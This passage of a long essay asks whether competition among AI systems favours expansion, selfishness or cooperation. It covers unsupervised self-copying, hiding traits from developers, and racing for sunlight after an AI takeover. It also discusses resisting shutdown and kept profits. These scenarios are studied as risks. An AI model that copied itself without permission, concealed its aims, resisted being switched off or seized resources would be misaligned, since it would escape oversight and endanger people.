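As an extreme measure, an actor could forbid any reasoning that might change its goals, which would halt its progress in philosophy. A reader objected that this might halt technology too, because using a new technology safely often means answering philosophical questions first. An actor that imposed the ban early could then fall behind. If technology has already stopped improving, as Hanson assumes for his frontier, the ban would be much less of a disadvantage.

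An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum gives at least a 30 percent chance that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely. Its main reason is the extra work of designing trustworthy successors. An actor that insists on passing on its exact goals must test each new design and avoid making copies it can't vouch for, while an actor content for any successor to hold power can skip this. Many colonies broke away from the countries that founded them, and some became very influential. The essay also notes that the most powerful societies today are not those that control their members' beliefs most strictly. These examples are weak evidence about AI systems, because no government has been able to copy its citizens or inspect their minds.

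Skipping the checks doesn't help an actor that cares about its goal. Suppose a careful actor leaves one successor per generation, always with the same goal, while a careless one leaves 1.05 on average, of which 90 percent keep its goal. The careless lineage grows by 5 percent a generation, but the number of its members with the original goal falls by 5.5 percent. A careful actor therefore has no reason to imitate the careless one, even though the careless lineage becomes larger than its own. The essay acknowledges this advantage of faithful copying and expects competition to favour some intermediate degree of stability. It conjectures that the degree is lower near unclaimed resources, where reckless expansion gains the most.

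This pressure would probably be strongest before the first interstellar launches, while actors are still redesigning themselves, because a probe of a finished design has no new kind of successor to test. If checking successors lengthened an actor's doubling time from 11 months to 12, one careless actor among a hundred would have only 1.9 percent of the total after ten years. But if it used the time it saved to launch a year earlier, careful rivals that set out from the same place at the same speed would stay a year behind.

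## Whether selection among AI systems favours grabbing or cooperation

Careful copying can keep one actor's goals intact, but competition may still change which goals are common among AI systems. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would favour selfish systems. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others.

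AI systems seem to meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies adapt them to different jobs, developers base new systems on old ones or imitate their rivals' systems, and customers adopt some much more widely than others. Developers can pass on traits without copying a system exactly, by reusing a successful design or its training data.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. If a firm can easily switch off one AI system but has built another so deeply into its daily work that removing it would stop that work, it will probably keep the second. An AI system that breaks the law when it can avoid getting caught also has more ways to make money than one that never breaks it. Systems that are hard to remove or that break the law undetected could therefore become common without anyone wanting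 them to.

### Evolution or domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems fit that definition so far, since developers decide which ones to build, release and discard.

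Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for killing. The traits that spread depend on what the breeders want, so someone who wanted rapid expansion could deliberately produce systems that maximise it.

Hendrycks expects commercial and military competition to wear down developers' caution. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries, because accidents were expensive and customers and regulators cared about safety. Pan Am, for example, went bankrupt partly because of the security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its developers poorly understand how it works. But plant breeders also chose which plants to grow for centuries without understanding genes,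 although some of their potatoes turned out poisonous.

The aviation example applies best when the fault harms the customer. Airline passengers don't want to crash, but the owner of an AI system may be happy for it to take unclaimed resources or a stranger's. Selection can also act on the owners. If owners whose systems expand faster gain resources at the expense of other owners, most AI systems will eventually belong to owners who chose expansion, however carefully each owner chose. For this reason, Bostrom thinks only a singleton could control the process.

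A capable AI system might also work out what its developers are selecting for and hide any trait they would reject. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system that hides selfish aims must already have them, so deception can't explain where the aims came from. For selection to produce them, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

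AI systems might seek resources even without selection, because resources help with almost any goal. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. Boudry says in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that it rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected. If the idea is right, domestication gives less protection than the comparison with dogs suggests.

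### How AI systems could go feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems reproduce without human supervision and compete for computing time and money over many generations. Such systems would probably evolve drives for survival and dominance. An AI system that copied itself onto computers without permission would be like a domestic animal that goes feral and regains control of its own reproduction.

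An AI system that can copy itself might still not spread far, because somebody has to pay for the computers. A system that could earn its own running costs would be harder to stop, and selection would then act on how it used its income. Suppose that a copy costs $100 a month to run and earns $110. If it spends all its profit on new copies, its lineage grows by 10 percent a month. If it sends half the profit to its owner, its lineage grows by 5 percent. If two such lineages started at the same size, the faster one would be about 16 times as large after five years. Even if only one copy in a thousand stopped paying its owner, its descendants would outnumber all the others after about 12 years. These numbers are invented, but selection could favour keeping resources in this way even if nobody had designed a disloyal system.

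In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), language-model agents gathered energy in a simulated world and could reproduce. With plenty of energy available, their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps and few died. Although the agents started under identical conditions, they differed in how they used energy for reproduction. Selection needs such variation, but the variation would also have to be heritable. Because so few agents died, the simulation is also a poor test of which variants would win.

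Human control would also end if AI systems designed their successors without people having any say. Boudry and Friederich don't think this would make selection blind. They expect intelligent systems to plan their own development, and ask why a superintelligence would leave it to clumsy trial and error. That seems right for a system without rivals. But if there are many systems, each can design its successors carefully and still be outgrown by a rival that designed its successors to grow faster. Nobody would then have chosen which designs become common, even though each design was deliberate.

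The dispute continued in 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned of the threats from AI that can evolve. Boudry replied in the same journal that AI was still domesticated and not yet a Darwinian threat. He notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the three critics also distinguish breeding from going feral. Much of the remaining disagreement therefore seems to be about how close AI is to going feral.

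### A market that selected wrong answers

A market can select among AI systems without anyone choosing the traits that spread. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers.

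Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost the agent 500. In another, mistakes carried no penalty, but the agent paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. In a third condition, the team removed two agents at random each round and copied the prompts of randomly chosen agents. The agents never learned the payment rules or their own results, so they couldn't plan around either. The team ran each condition ten times.

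| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Final agents from the leading founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 47% |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 93% |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 32% |

In the market that charged for tokens, prompts told agents to answer without showing any work, and one prompt included the line "Silence is mandatory". Agents broke even at 100 tokens per answer, but the final average was 160, so the typical agent was still losing money and selection was probably still under way. In the market with fines, agents had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even, and the final population did better than that.

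The random condition matters because rewriting a prompt can change it in a consistent direction even without selection. Accuracy and token use both rose in the random condition, though neither change was statistically significant. Selection clearly lowered both in the market that charged for tokens and raised accuracy in the market with fines, but the experiment can't show that selection also caused the rise in token use there.

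Wrong answers spread, although nobody rewarded them, because agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. The correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. This supports Hendrycks's claim that selection can spread traits nobody asked for. However, anyone running a real arithmetic service would presumably notice that 90 percent of the answers were wrong and select against them.

The experiment is also a reason to doubt that markets always favour grabbing. When computation cost money, the agents that used less of it took over. Such selection would favour taking a lot only where resources were free, or where using more of them earned more than it cost. Unclaimed matter in space might satisfy both conditions.

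Pilgrim and colleagues also summarise a 2026 experiment by Zonghao Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Each agent in this experiment changed itself, whereas the population in the arithmetic market changed because some agents replaced others.

### How competition can produce cooperation

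In his 2025 keynote, Millidge argued that competition also produces kindness. A cooperative group can beat individuals who fight one another. But each member can gain even more by enjoying the benefits without contributing, so a lasting group needs ways to discourage this. Affection keeps useful partners together, and anger leads people to punish cheats. Even envy helps, because it makes people resist anyone who is becoming too powerful. Cultures then turn these drives into values they can teach, such as honesty and justice. A rule against stealing, for example, saves people from working out the likely consequences of each theft.

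For selection to favour cooperation, agents must have roughly equal power and something to gain from one another. They must also meet repeatedly, remember who cheated and be able to communicate. Millidge adds that they can't be too good at calculation, because an agent wouldn't need a general rule against stealing if it could always work out whether a particular theft would benefit it.

AI systems might meet some of these conditions better than people do. They could share their internal states directly, inspect one another for signs of deception, remember a betrayal indefinitely, and perhaps even merge. But two systems that each cared about only one thing would have less to trade than two people with many interests, and a very powerful system might not need partners at all. Millidge notes, though, that the strongest system can still be weaker than all the others combined, in which case they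 could form a coalition against it.

Better cooperation could also make groups much larger. A pharaoh who sent a general to conquer new land risked the general trying to become pharaoh, but an AI system could reduce this risk by sending a copy of itself. Millidge imagines such groups growing into "super-minds", which might eventually merge into a singleton. The threat from within would resemble cancer, in that some members might stop serving the whole and start reproducing for themselves.

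### Experiments with imitation

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated people copying one another's choice of AI assistant. Three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, wrote strategies for three games under instructions to be either collective or selfish. Each of 512 simulated users chose a model and an attitude. After each set of games, every user compared results with a randomly chosen peer and was more likely to copy that peer's choices if the peer had earned more. Occasionally a choice changed at random. The team ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run.

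In the public goods game, each player either keeps a unit or contributes it, and the group shares twice the total contributed. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the common resource game, players choose whether to harvest a regrowing stock with restraint or intensively. The stock recovers fully if all harvest with restraint, but never does if all harvest intensively in the first round. Welfare in the table runs from 0 percent for the worst possible total payoff to 100 percent for the best.

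| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

The selfish attitude took over in large groups in all three games. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help cooperation because some, by chance, contain only cooperators, who then do well enough for others to copy them. Group size also changes the payoffs in the public goods game. A player who contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of 4 but only about 3 percent in a group of 64, so the player's net loss is nearly twice as large in the bigger group.

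The instructions didn't fully determine how greedy a strategy was. In the common resource game with groups of 4, about 84 percent of users ended up with Gemini, split almost evenly between the two attitudes. Gemini's strategies did well in these groups even when every player had the selfish instruction. A selfish strategy can still hold back if the player expects to need the resource later.

These results fit Millidge's account, because the games left out much of what he thinks cooperation needs. Players were anonymous and couldn't communicate. They saw only how many others had cooperated, so they couldn't punish or avoid a particular cheat. Willis and colleagues present the outcomes as the direction imitation pushes a population, not as forecasts. Real users might keep an assistant out of habit or because they prefer not to exploit others.

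Punishment can shift selection from defection to cooperation. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents played a game about sharing a restaurant bill and imitated one another over ten rounds. Without punishment, defectors took over by the second round. When punishment reduced the target's payoff much more than the punisher's, the agents shifted to cooperation.

Whether cooperation spreads may also depend on the underlying model. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) let agents give resources to one another over ten generations. The more successful half survived each generation and advised the newcomers. According to Pilgrim and colleagues' summary, cooperation rose among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and didn't rise reliably with Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no condition in which survival was random, so it couldn't separate the effect of selection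 from each model's tendency to write more or less generous strategies.

### Cooperating without valuing it

A commenter on Millidge's talk objected that an agent can cooperate because it is useful, without caring about cooperation or its partners. Humans value friendship for its own sake, partly because evolution gave them drives that they can't easily discard. A capable AI system could instead learn friendly behaviour only because it works. It would then betray its allies if betrayal worked better, as easily as a person switches to a better appointment calendar.

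One commenter in the discussion conceded that competition doesn't reliably produce goodness, but pointed out that it did produce things people call good during human evolution. The same commenter acknowledged that cooperation among AI systems might not include humans. Another noted that people have often treated less powerful species badly, even when they cooperate well with one another.

Bostrom describes a way for cooperation to last even if nobody values it. Advanced agents might be able to inspect one another's minds and bind themselves permanently to an alliance. Agents that cared about happiness and play could then bargain for a place in an alliance while it still needed members, and remain safe after it had won. This would work only if no member could later undo its commitments, and if these agents secured good terms before they became too weak to bargain.

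Members of an alliance may cooperate sincerely and still grab unclaimed matter as fast as they can, because it has no owner who could retaliate or refuse to trade. Hanson's threads of colonists, for example, cooperate internally but race their neighbours. If cooperation makes a group more efficient, selection for cooperation could speed up the group's expansion. Cooperation would restrain expansion only if the group included actors who wanted the resources left alone and had enough power to insist.

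### Life among the winners

Selection also affects whether anyone will be there to experience the future. Bostrom imagines software copies of human minds competing for work. As technology improves, a copy can hire specialised modules to do its accounts, put its thoughts into words and eventually make its decisions. Copies that insist on doing everything themselves may enjoy it, but they lose business to more efficient rivals. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced economy made up entirely of unconscious parts, with nobody to benefit from it.

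In a second scenario, the workers remain conscious but spend all their time on repetitive work. Friendship, art and games disappear because they no longer help anyone compete. Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, but he sees no good reason to be confident that evolution will avoid them.

One reason for hope is that evolution produced play and art, perhaps partly as displays of ability. A peacock's large tail, for example, shows that the bird is healthy enough to carry it. But Bostrom doubts that advanced agents would need such displays. Lenders already rely more on borrowers' bank statements than on their expensive watches, and an auditor might be able to inspect an AI system's abilities directly. Displays can also be pure waste, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest destroyed their own wealth to outdo their rivals.

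Carlsmith thinks a world of expansion maximisers might be less bleak than Bostrom's scenario, because the maximisers would have to be highly intelligent. If any mind that understands itself and its surroundings well enough is conscious, such a world would contain a great deal of consciousness. Bostrom's scenario depends on the opposite possibility, that the most efficient arrangement consists of parts that don't need to be conscious, and nobody knows which is right.

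In the arithmetic market, selection for short answers also reduced accuracy because length and accuracy were linked in the model. If consciousness is linked to intelligence in a similar way, selection for intelligence would preserve it. But longer or stronger selection might produce designs that are intelligent but not conscious. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure than about consciousness, and he doubts that useful cooperation would extend to the weak. He expects there would still be war. He compares such a world to nature, which some people admire and others find appalling. He thinks unrestrained competition could turn out badly enough that nobody should simply allow it.

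The outcome of selection might at least be varied, because competitiveness may not form a single ranking. Carlsmith points out that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Among AI actors, raiders might defeat fast growers, well-defended actors might exhaust the raiders, and fast growers might then outgrow the well-defended. Each kind would become common in turn, and none would win permanently. An actor that stopped expanding at 10 units would still need some way to keep them through every stage of the cycle.

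## The race on Earth and around the Sun

Long before any starship leaves, AI actors could compete for factories, electricity and sunlight. That competition could decide who gets to launch starships. It would also take place where people live, so even those who took no part in it could end up worse off.

### How a lead compounds

If all countries grow at the same steady rate, nobody's share of world output changes. Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of advanced AI, argued in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that AI could end this balance. Today a country can build more machines but can't manufacture workers. If AI and robots could do every job, it could turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. In Davidson's simplest model, an economy that starts at size Y₀ has the following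 size after t years:

Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

The growth rate is k × Y, where k is a constant, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. In the table, which uses invented numbers, one bloc of countries starts with 60 units of yearly output and the rest of the world with 40, and k is 0.0005.

| Year | Larger bloc's output | Its doubling time at that moment | Everyone else's output | Their doubling time | Larger bloc's share |
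|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 23 years | 40 | 35 years | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 9 years | 67 | 21 years | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 28 months | 100 | 14 years | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 12 weeks | 118 | 12 years | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output a few months later, so something would have to slow growth before then. Davidson thinks economies with mature technology might double in weeks, though he notes most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

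A country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world, because the other countries can trade with each other. The United States produces about a quarter, so if it acted alone, the others could form a larger bloc and outgrow it. If AI made the US economy eight times as large relative to everyone else's, it would have about 73 percent. Davidson gets a similar figure from Britain's rise during the industrial revolution, and notes that the US and its allies together already produce more than half.

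Cutting off trade would reduce output, since no country can make everything that advanced chips require. Davidson imagines output falling to a third of its previous level everywhere. The leader would keep its share of world output, and if its economy doubled every year, it would return to its previous level in about 19 months.

He finds it harder to answer the objection that laggards can copy the leader. China and Japan once grew much faster than the United States by adopting technology others had already developed. AI might spread in the same way, because American AI companies would compete to sell their systems abroad. If an American AI taught German workers to build better robots in German factories, the robots would be in Germany. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects copying to slow sharply once AI systems do the research,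 since no human would know the secrets well enough to leak them. In that case, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone unless the others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This argument addresses leaks, but not companies selling the technology openly.

To prevent copying, a government would have to block sales that would make its country richer. A government that wanted wealth would allow the sales, while one that wanted a larger share of the world might block them. This route to dominance therefore favours actors that care about their position relative to others, much as an open frontier favours those that care about expansion.

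The winners might not stay united. If 51 of 100 equal actors formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Actors who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would face less risk of splitting because its government could stop a breakaway.

Davidson considers it unlikely but plausible that a single company could outgrow the world. Suppose a company acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and had nine months before rivals matched its AI. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion, so the company's capital would have to double roughly every month to catch up in time. If it doubled once a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AI reaches human level, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later wrote that he had come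 to find faster doubling more plausible, because software might improve very rapidly before the physical build-out began.

Companies are already building ahead of their income. By the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. Much of this is for data centres, but the total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated purchases. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, put the 2026 capital spending of four of these firms at nearly three times the level of two years earlier. This spending had pushed Oracle, Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026),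 in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reported the same of Amazon for the third quarter, but not of Microsoft. The pattern fits a race in which each firm fears falling behind, although a firm without rivals might spend as much if it expected large enough profits. It is not yet selection of goals, which would require firms or AI systems with a lasting disposition to expand to displace those without it. So far the same few companies have raised their spending together, and their managers could cut it again.

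### From the Earth to the Sun

Heat limits how far anyone can expand on Earth. People use about 18 trillion watts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. If they used about 67 times as much, the waste heat would equal 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs and warm the surface by about 0.7°C, without counting any greenhouse effect. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in about six years. A little more than three years later, the warming would be about 7°C.

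The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so an actor that wants much more energy has good reason to build in space. A *Dyson swarm* is a cloud of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. A swarm that caught a thousandth of the Sun's light would receive about two million times as much power as reaches the Earth in sunlight, or about 20 billion times as much as people now use.

Jordan Stone, who writes about the governance of space, describes three stages at which one actor could take control of the long-run future. In the first, it dominates the Earth through AI or self-copying machines. If nobody does, someone might dominate the solar system with a Dyson swarm, and if that doesn't happen either, the contest moves to the galaxy. Stone guesses that the first stage will account for about 70 percent of what determines the long-term future, and the second for nearly all the rest. He thinks that construction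 of a swarm could begin between 2035 and 2060 and take 20 to 60 years, but he admitted to a reader that he had not properly justified the construction time.

He ranks the Sun above the stars because whoever controls the Sun's energy can also control who leaves for them. If one actor set out for the nearest star while another built a swarm, the traveller would have to rely on rockets or on lasers powered from near the Earth. The builder would soon have vastly more energy, and might block the traveller's lasers or launch faster craft. This gives an expansion maximiser a reason to stay at home at first, much as Hanson's colonists wait before launching.

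A swarm can power its own growth, because each new collector helps supply energy for the mining and manufacture of the next. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for taking Mercury apart over 31 years, 99 percent of the material comes out in the last four years. Stone calculates that a rival starting four years late would need about 80 times the leader's original investment to catch up, or $40 billion if the leader had begun with $500 million.

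A commenter replied that no capable rival would wait that long. Anyone who could build self-copying industry in space could presumably build it on Earth too, and would know that a year's delay could be decisive. Waiting would be like the United States choosing not to grow its economy for a century. So the more valuable a lead would be, the less likely capable rivals are to allow one.

The table shows the share of sunlight claimed by the first of two actors that differ only in when they start. Each keeps doubling its collectors until together they have claimed all of it.

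| Doubling time | One month's lead | One year's lead | Five years' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 51% | 67% | 97% |
| 1 month | 67% | 99.98% | nearly 100% |
| 1 week | 95% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

If the commenter is right, long leads are unlikely among actors with the same technology, but even a month's lead is enough when doubling takes a week. Stone answered that a weaker country might also choose to start early, if stronger ones were busy competing on Earth or unwilling to invest so much in space. He thought there was a small chance that the country could disguise the project as asteroid mining. Another reader found this far-fetched, since most of the necessary technology doesn't exist and developing it would take a research effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be hard to keep secret.

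Even without a lead, racing for the Sun could make an existing division of power permanent. If countries claimed sunlight in proportion to their output, one with 90 percent of world output would get 90 percent of the sunlight. Davidson points out that it could keep its hold on the Sun even after others caught up with its technology. But the division might remain unstable, because collectors nearer the Sun shade those farther out. Stone suggests that rivals could keep building closer to the Sun until their equipment overheated.

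### A little sunlight for the Earth

A complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit would leave the Earth dark and frozen unless its builders made an exception. The exception seems cheap. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of area πR², where R is its radius, and the Sun's light spreads over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is the distance between them. The fraction that hits the Earth is therefore

R² / (4d²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

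or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Over a year, that is as much energy as the Sun emits in 14 thousandths of a second.

A simple hole in the swarm would have to be larger than this suggests, because the Earth receives light from the Sun's whole disc. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the hole would be about 850,000 km across and take up 14 millionths of the shell. Most of the light passing through it would miss the Earth, but collectors farther out could catch that light. The total energy lost could therefore stay close to the smaller figure, though this would require some extra construction.

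Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development conclude that superintelligent AI systems would leave the Earth alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued against this in MIRI's 2024 *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, is $77. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford it, and a superintelligence would likewise need some reason to leave the Earth its sunlight, even though the share is so small.

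Yudkowsky also doesn't expect people to be able to buy the sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade, compared with not trading, even if one is better at producing everything, but an AI system might also be able to take what it wants. Human labor might also become worth less than the cost of living, just as many owners found that a horse's work was no longer worth its feed when cars replaced horses.

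The argument also requires at least one AI system that would try to capture all the sunlight, and Yudkowsky expects developers to build one. If a company built a system that stopped at one small solar panel in the woods, it would consider the system a failure and build another. If that company gave up, its competitors would continue. This is the hundred-actor case again, with developers adding actors until one keeps expanding.

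Many replies in the LessWrong discussion *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* accepted that indifferent AI systems would take the light but doubted that AI systems would be wholly indifferent. One commenter noted that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77 in question. Others answered that he chose the causes, and that humanity would be only one of countless things an AI system might care about. But people would be asking to keep something they already had. One reader suggested that a closer comparison is a founder whose company earned $77 a year until Arnault took it over and made it worth billions, and who now asks for $77 a year to live on.

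Christiano had pointed out more generally that people spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on minor concerns, including animals and fictional characters. A trillionth of world output is about $100 a year. He didn't think anyone could be confident that an AI system would care less than that about the civilisation that made it.

An AI system that cares slightly about people might still not keep them alive. If industry is dismantling the Earth, air and food become expensive products, and an AI system that would give up a dollar for someone's life might not pay for the space habitat that person would need. It might also care about a distorted version of people and preserve that instead. *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"* adds that an AI system could change its mind during a long project. If it decided 500 separate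 times whether to keep sparing the Earth, with a 99 percent chance of sparing it each time, the Earth would have less than a 1 percent chance of surviving. A reliable AI system could avoid this by deciding once and keeping to it.

### What a race adds to the price

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month. AI systems that had taken over and faced no rivals would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He guesses there is about a 70 percent chance that they would care enough to accept that loss and would actually keep people alive. Allowing for the chance that they care a great deal, he estimates a risk of about 25 percent that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity.

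One of his exceptions is an industrial race that the AI systems can't coordinate to stop, in which a month's delay reduces a racer's share. Suppose ten equal actors double their holdings every year until nothing is left to claim, and one falls a month behind because it protects people. It ends up with 9.5 percent of the total instead of 10, a loss of about a twentieth of its holdings. If holdings double every month, it loses almost half, and if they double every week, about 95 percent. As a fraction of holdings, even the smallest of these losses is some 50 million times as large as the loss to an actor without rivals.

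Christiano thought conflict among AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, because moving a few days faster could win one of them a much larger share of resources. A few days would make that much difference only if growth were very rapid. A two-day lead gives an actor 22 percent more than its rival if holdings double every week, but only 0.4 percent more if they double every year. A short lead could still matter in a slower race if it let one side win a decisive battle.

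The Earth's sunlight would add little to these losses by the end of the race, but it would matter more at the start. An actor collecting only ten times as much light as reaches the Earth would get 10 percent more energy by taking the Earth's share too, equal to about seven weeks' growth at one doubling a year. The Earth is therefore most valuable to a racer early on, when most of its factories are still on Earth and its rivals are close. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* raises the possibility that hard competition at this stage could boil the oceans before people had taken precautions.

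A racer that wanted to save people would probably choose the method that used the fewest resources. Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would take more resources than keeping people alive in shelters, and that keeping them as software copies might take only a trillionth of long-run resources. So people could survive the race and still lose the oceans, the climate and most of what they owned. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, doubts that people would die just as a side effect of industry, because they would fight back. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. Fighting back would give racers a second reason to remove people.

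If all ten actors agreed to wait a month, none would lose share to the others, and the delay would again reduce each one's resources by less than a billionth. Without an agreement, each has a reason to let another actor take the loss. Suppose that each would give up 1 percent of its holdings to save humanity, and that any of them could do it alone by falling a month behind. At one doubling a year, that delay would reduce the actor's holdings by 5 percent, so none does it, although the ten together would be willing to give up twice as much as the rescue requires.

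If waste heat is the danger, all the actors have to hold back to prevent it. Suppose nine of the ten shut down their industry on Earth and the tenth keeps doubling every year. The tenth will still reach any level of heat output the ten would have reached together, about three years and four months later.

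## Whether satiable goals would let actors stop expanding

The race to expand would end on its own if every actor eventually had enough resources. Whether an actor reaches that point depends on how much it gains from each additional unit, which economists describe with a utility curve.

### Three utility curves

Let x be the number of units an actor holds. Suppose that its goal needs about 10 units, like the goals of the ninety-nine contented actors in the hundred-actor case. The value it gets from its holdings, its utility U, might follow any of three formulas:

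- linear: U = x/10
- bounded but always rising: U = 1 − e^(−x/10)
- flat above a threshold: U = x/10 up to 10 units, and U = 1 beyond that

| Units held | Linear | Bounded but always rising | Flat above 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.993 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.99995 | 1 |

An actor with the linear curve gains as much from its thousandth unit as from its first. With the bounded curve, the first 50 units provide more than 99 percent of the value the actor could ever get, but every further unit adds something. With the flat curve, units after the tenth add nothing.

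Growth usually costs an actor something it values, such as effort or exposure to accidents. Let c be the cost of one more unit, in the same terms as U. The linear actor grows without end if c is below 0.1. The bounded actor stops when its gain from the next unit, e^(−x/10)/10, has fallen to c, which happens at

x = 10 ln(1/(10c))

The actor stops expanding at 46 units if c is a thousandth and at 253 units if c is a trillionth, so making growth a billion times easier increases the amount it wants only about 5.5 times.

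Other bounded curves flatten much more slowly. With R/(R + 10), the earlier example of a bounded goal, an actor would stop at 90 units if c were a thousandth, but at about 3.2 million if c were a trillionth. So knowing that a goal is bounded isn't enough to predict when an actor will stop.

If growth has no downside, an actor with either bounded curve never stops, and an actor with the flat curve has no preference between stopping and continuing. It might leave the remaining resources alone, or it might take them because its owner asks. An actor has a positive reason to stop only if having too much is bad for its goal, as in homeostasis, where a body keeps its temperature from going too high or too low.

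The curve also affects which risks an actor will take. An actor with 10 units and the linear curve would stake them all on any chance above one in a thousand of winning 10,000. With the bounded curve it would need a chance of more than 63 percent, and with the flat curve it would refuse if there were any chance of losing. Satisfied actors therefore have much less reason to gamble on a war. But an actor that still lacks what it needs may be reckless. If having fewer than 10 units is worth nothing to it and it has 9, it could stake everything on a small chance of getting one more.

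The formulas leave out how long an actor needs its resources to last and how many copies it makes. A habitat that burns one unit of fuel a century needs only 100 units to last 10,000 years, but 100 million to last 10 billion. If a contented actor doubles its copies every year for ten years and each copy wants 10 units, the 1,024 copies would want 10,240 units, more than the whole stock in the hundred-actor case. Assadi makes a related point about people, that if there is a limit to the wealth anyone can extract from fixed resources, population growth could eventually push incomes back down to subsistence, however modest each person's wants.

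### Why an actor with enough might want more

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, try to acquire resources and resist being switched off. Bostrom argued in 2012 that an agent might keep acquiring resources even if its goal was to make just 32 paper clips. Once it had made them, it could use more resources to check that it had made 32 and that each met the specification.

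Bostrom's argument applies to an agent that loses nothing it values by acquiring more resources. Even a tiny loss from each inspection would eventually make the agent stop checking. Suppose it sees a one-in-a-million chance that it miscounted, and each inspection halves that chance. The first inspection gains it half a millionth of the goal's value, and the second gains a quarter of a millionth. If each inspection also loses it a billionth of the goal's value, the agent stops after nine.

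Guarding against accidents also takes fairly few resources, as long as the accidents are independent. If accidents destroy one 10-unit project in ten each century, an actor that builds nine copies has a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them all in the same century. It then holds 90 units and has little reason to want more.

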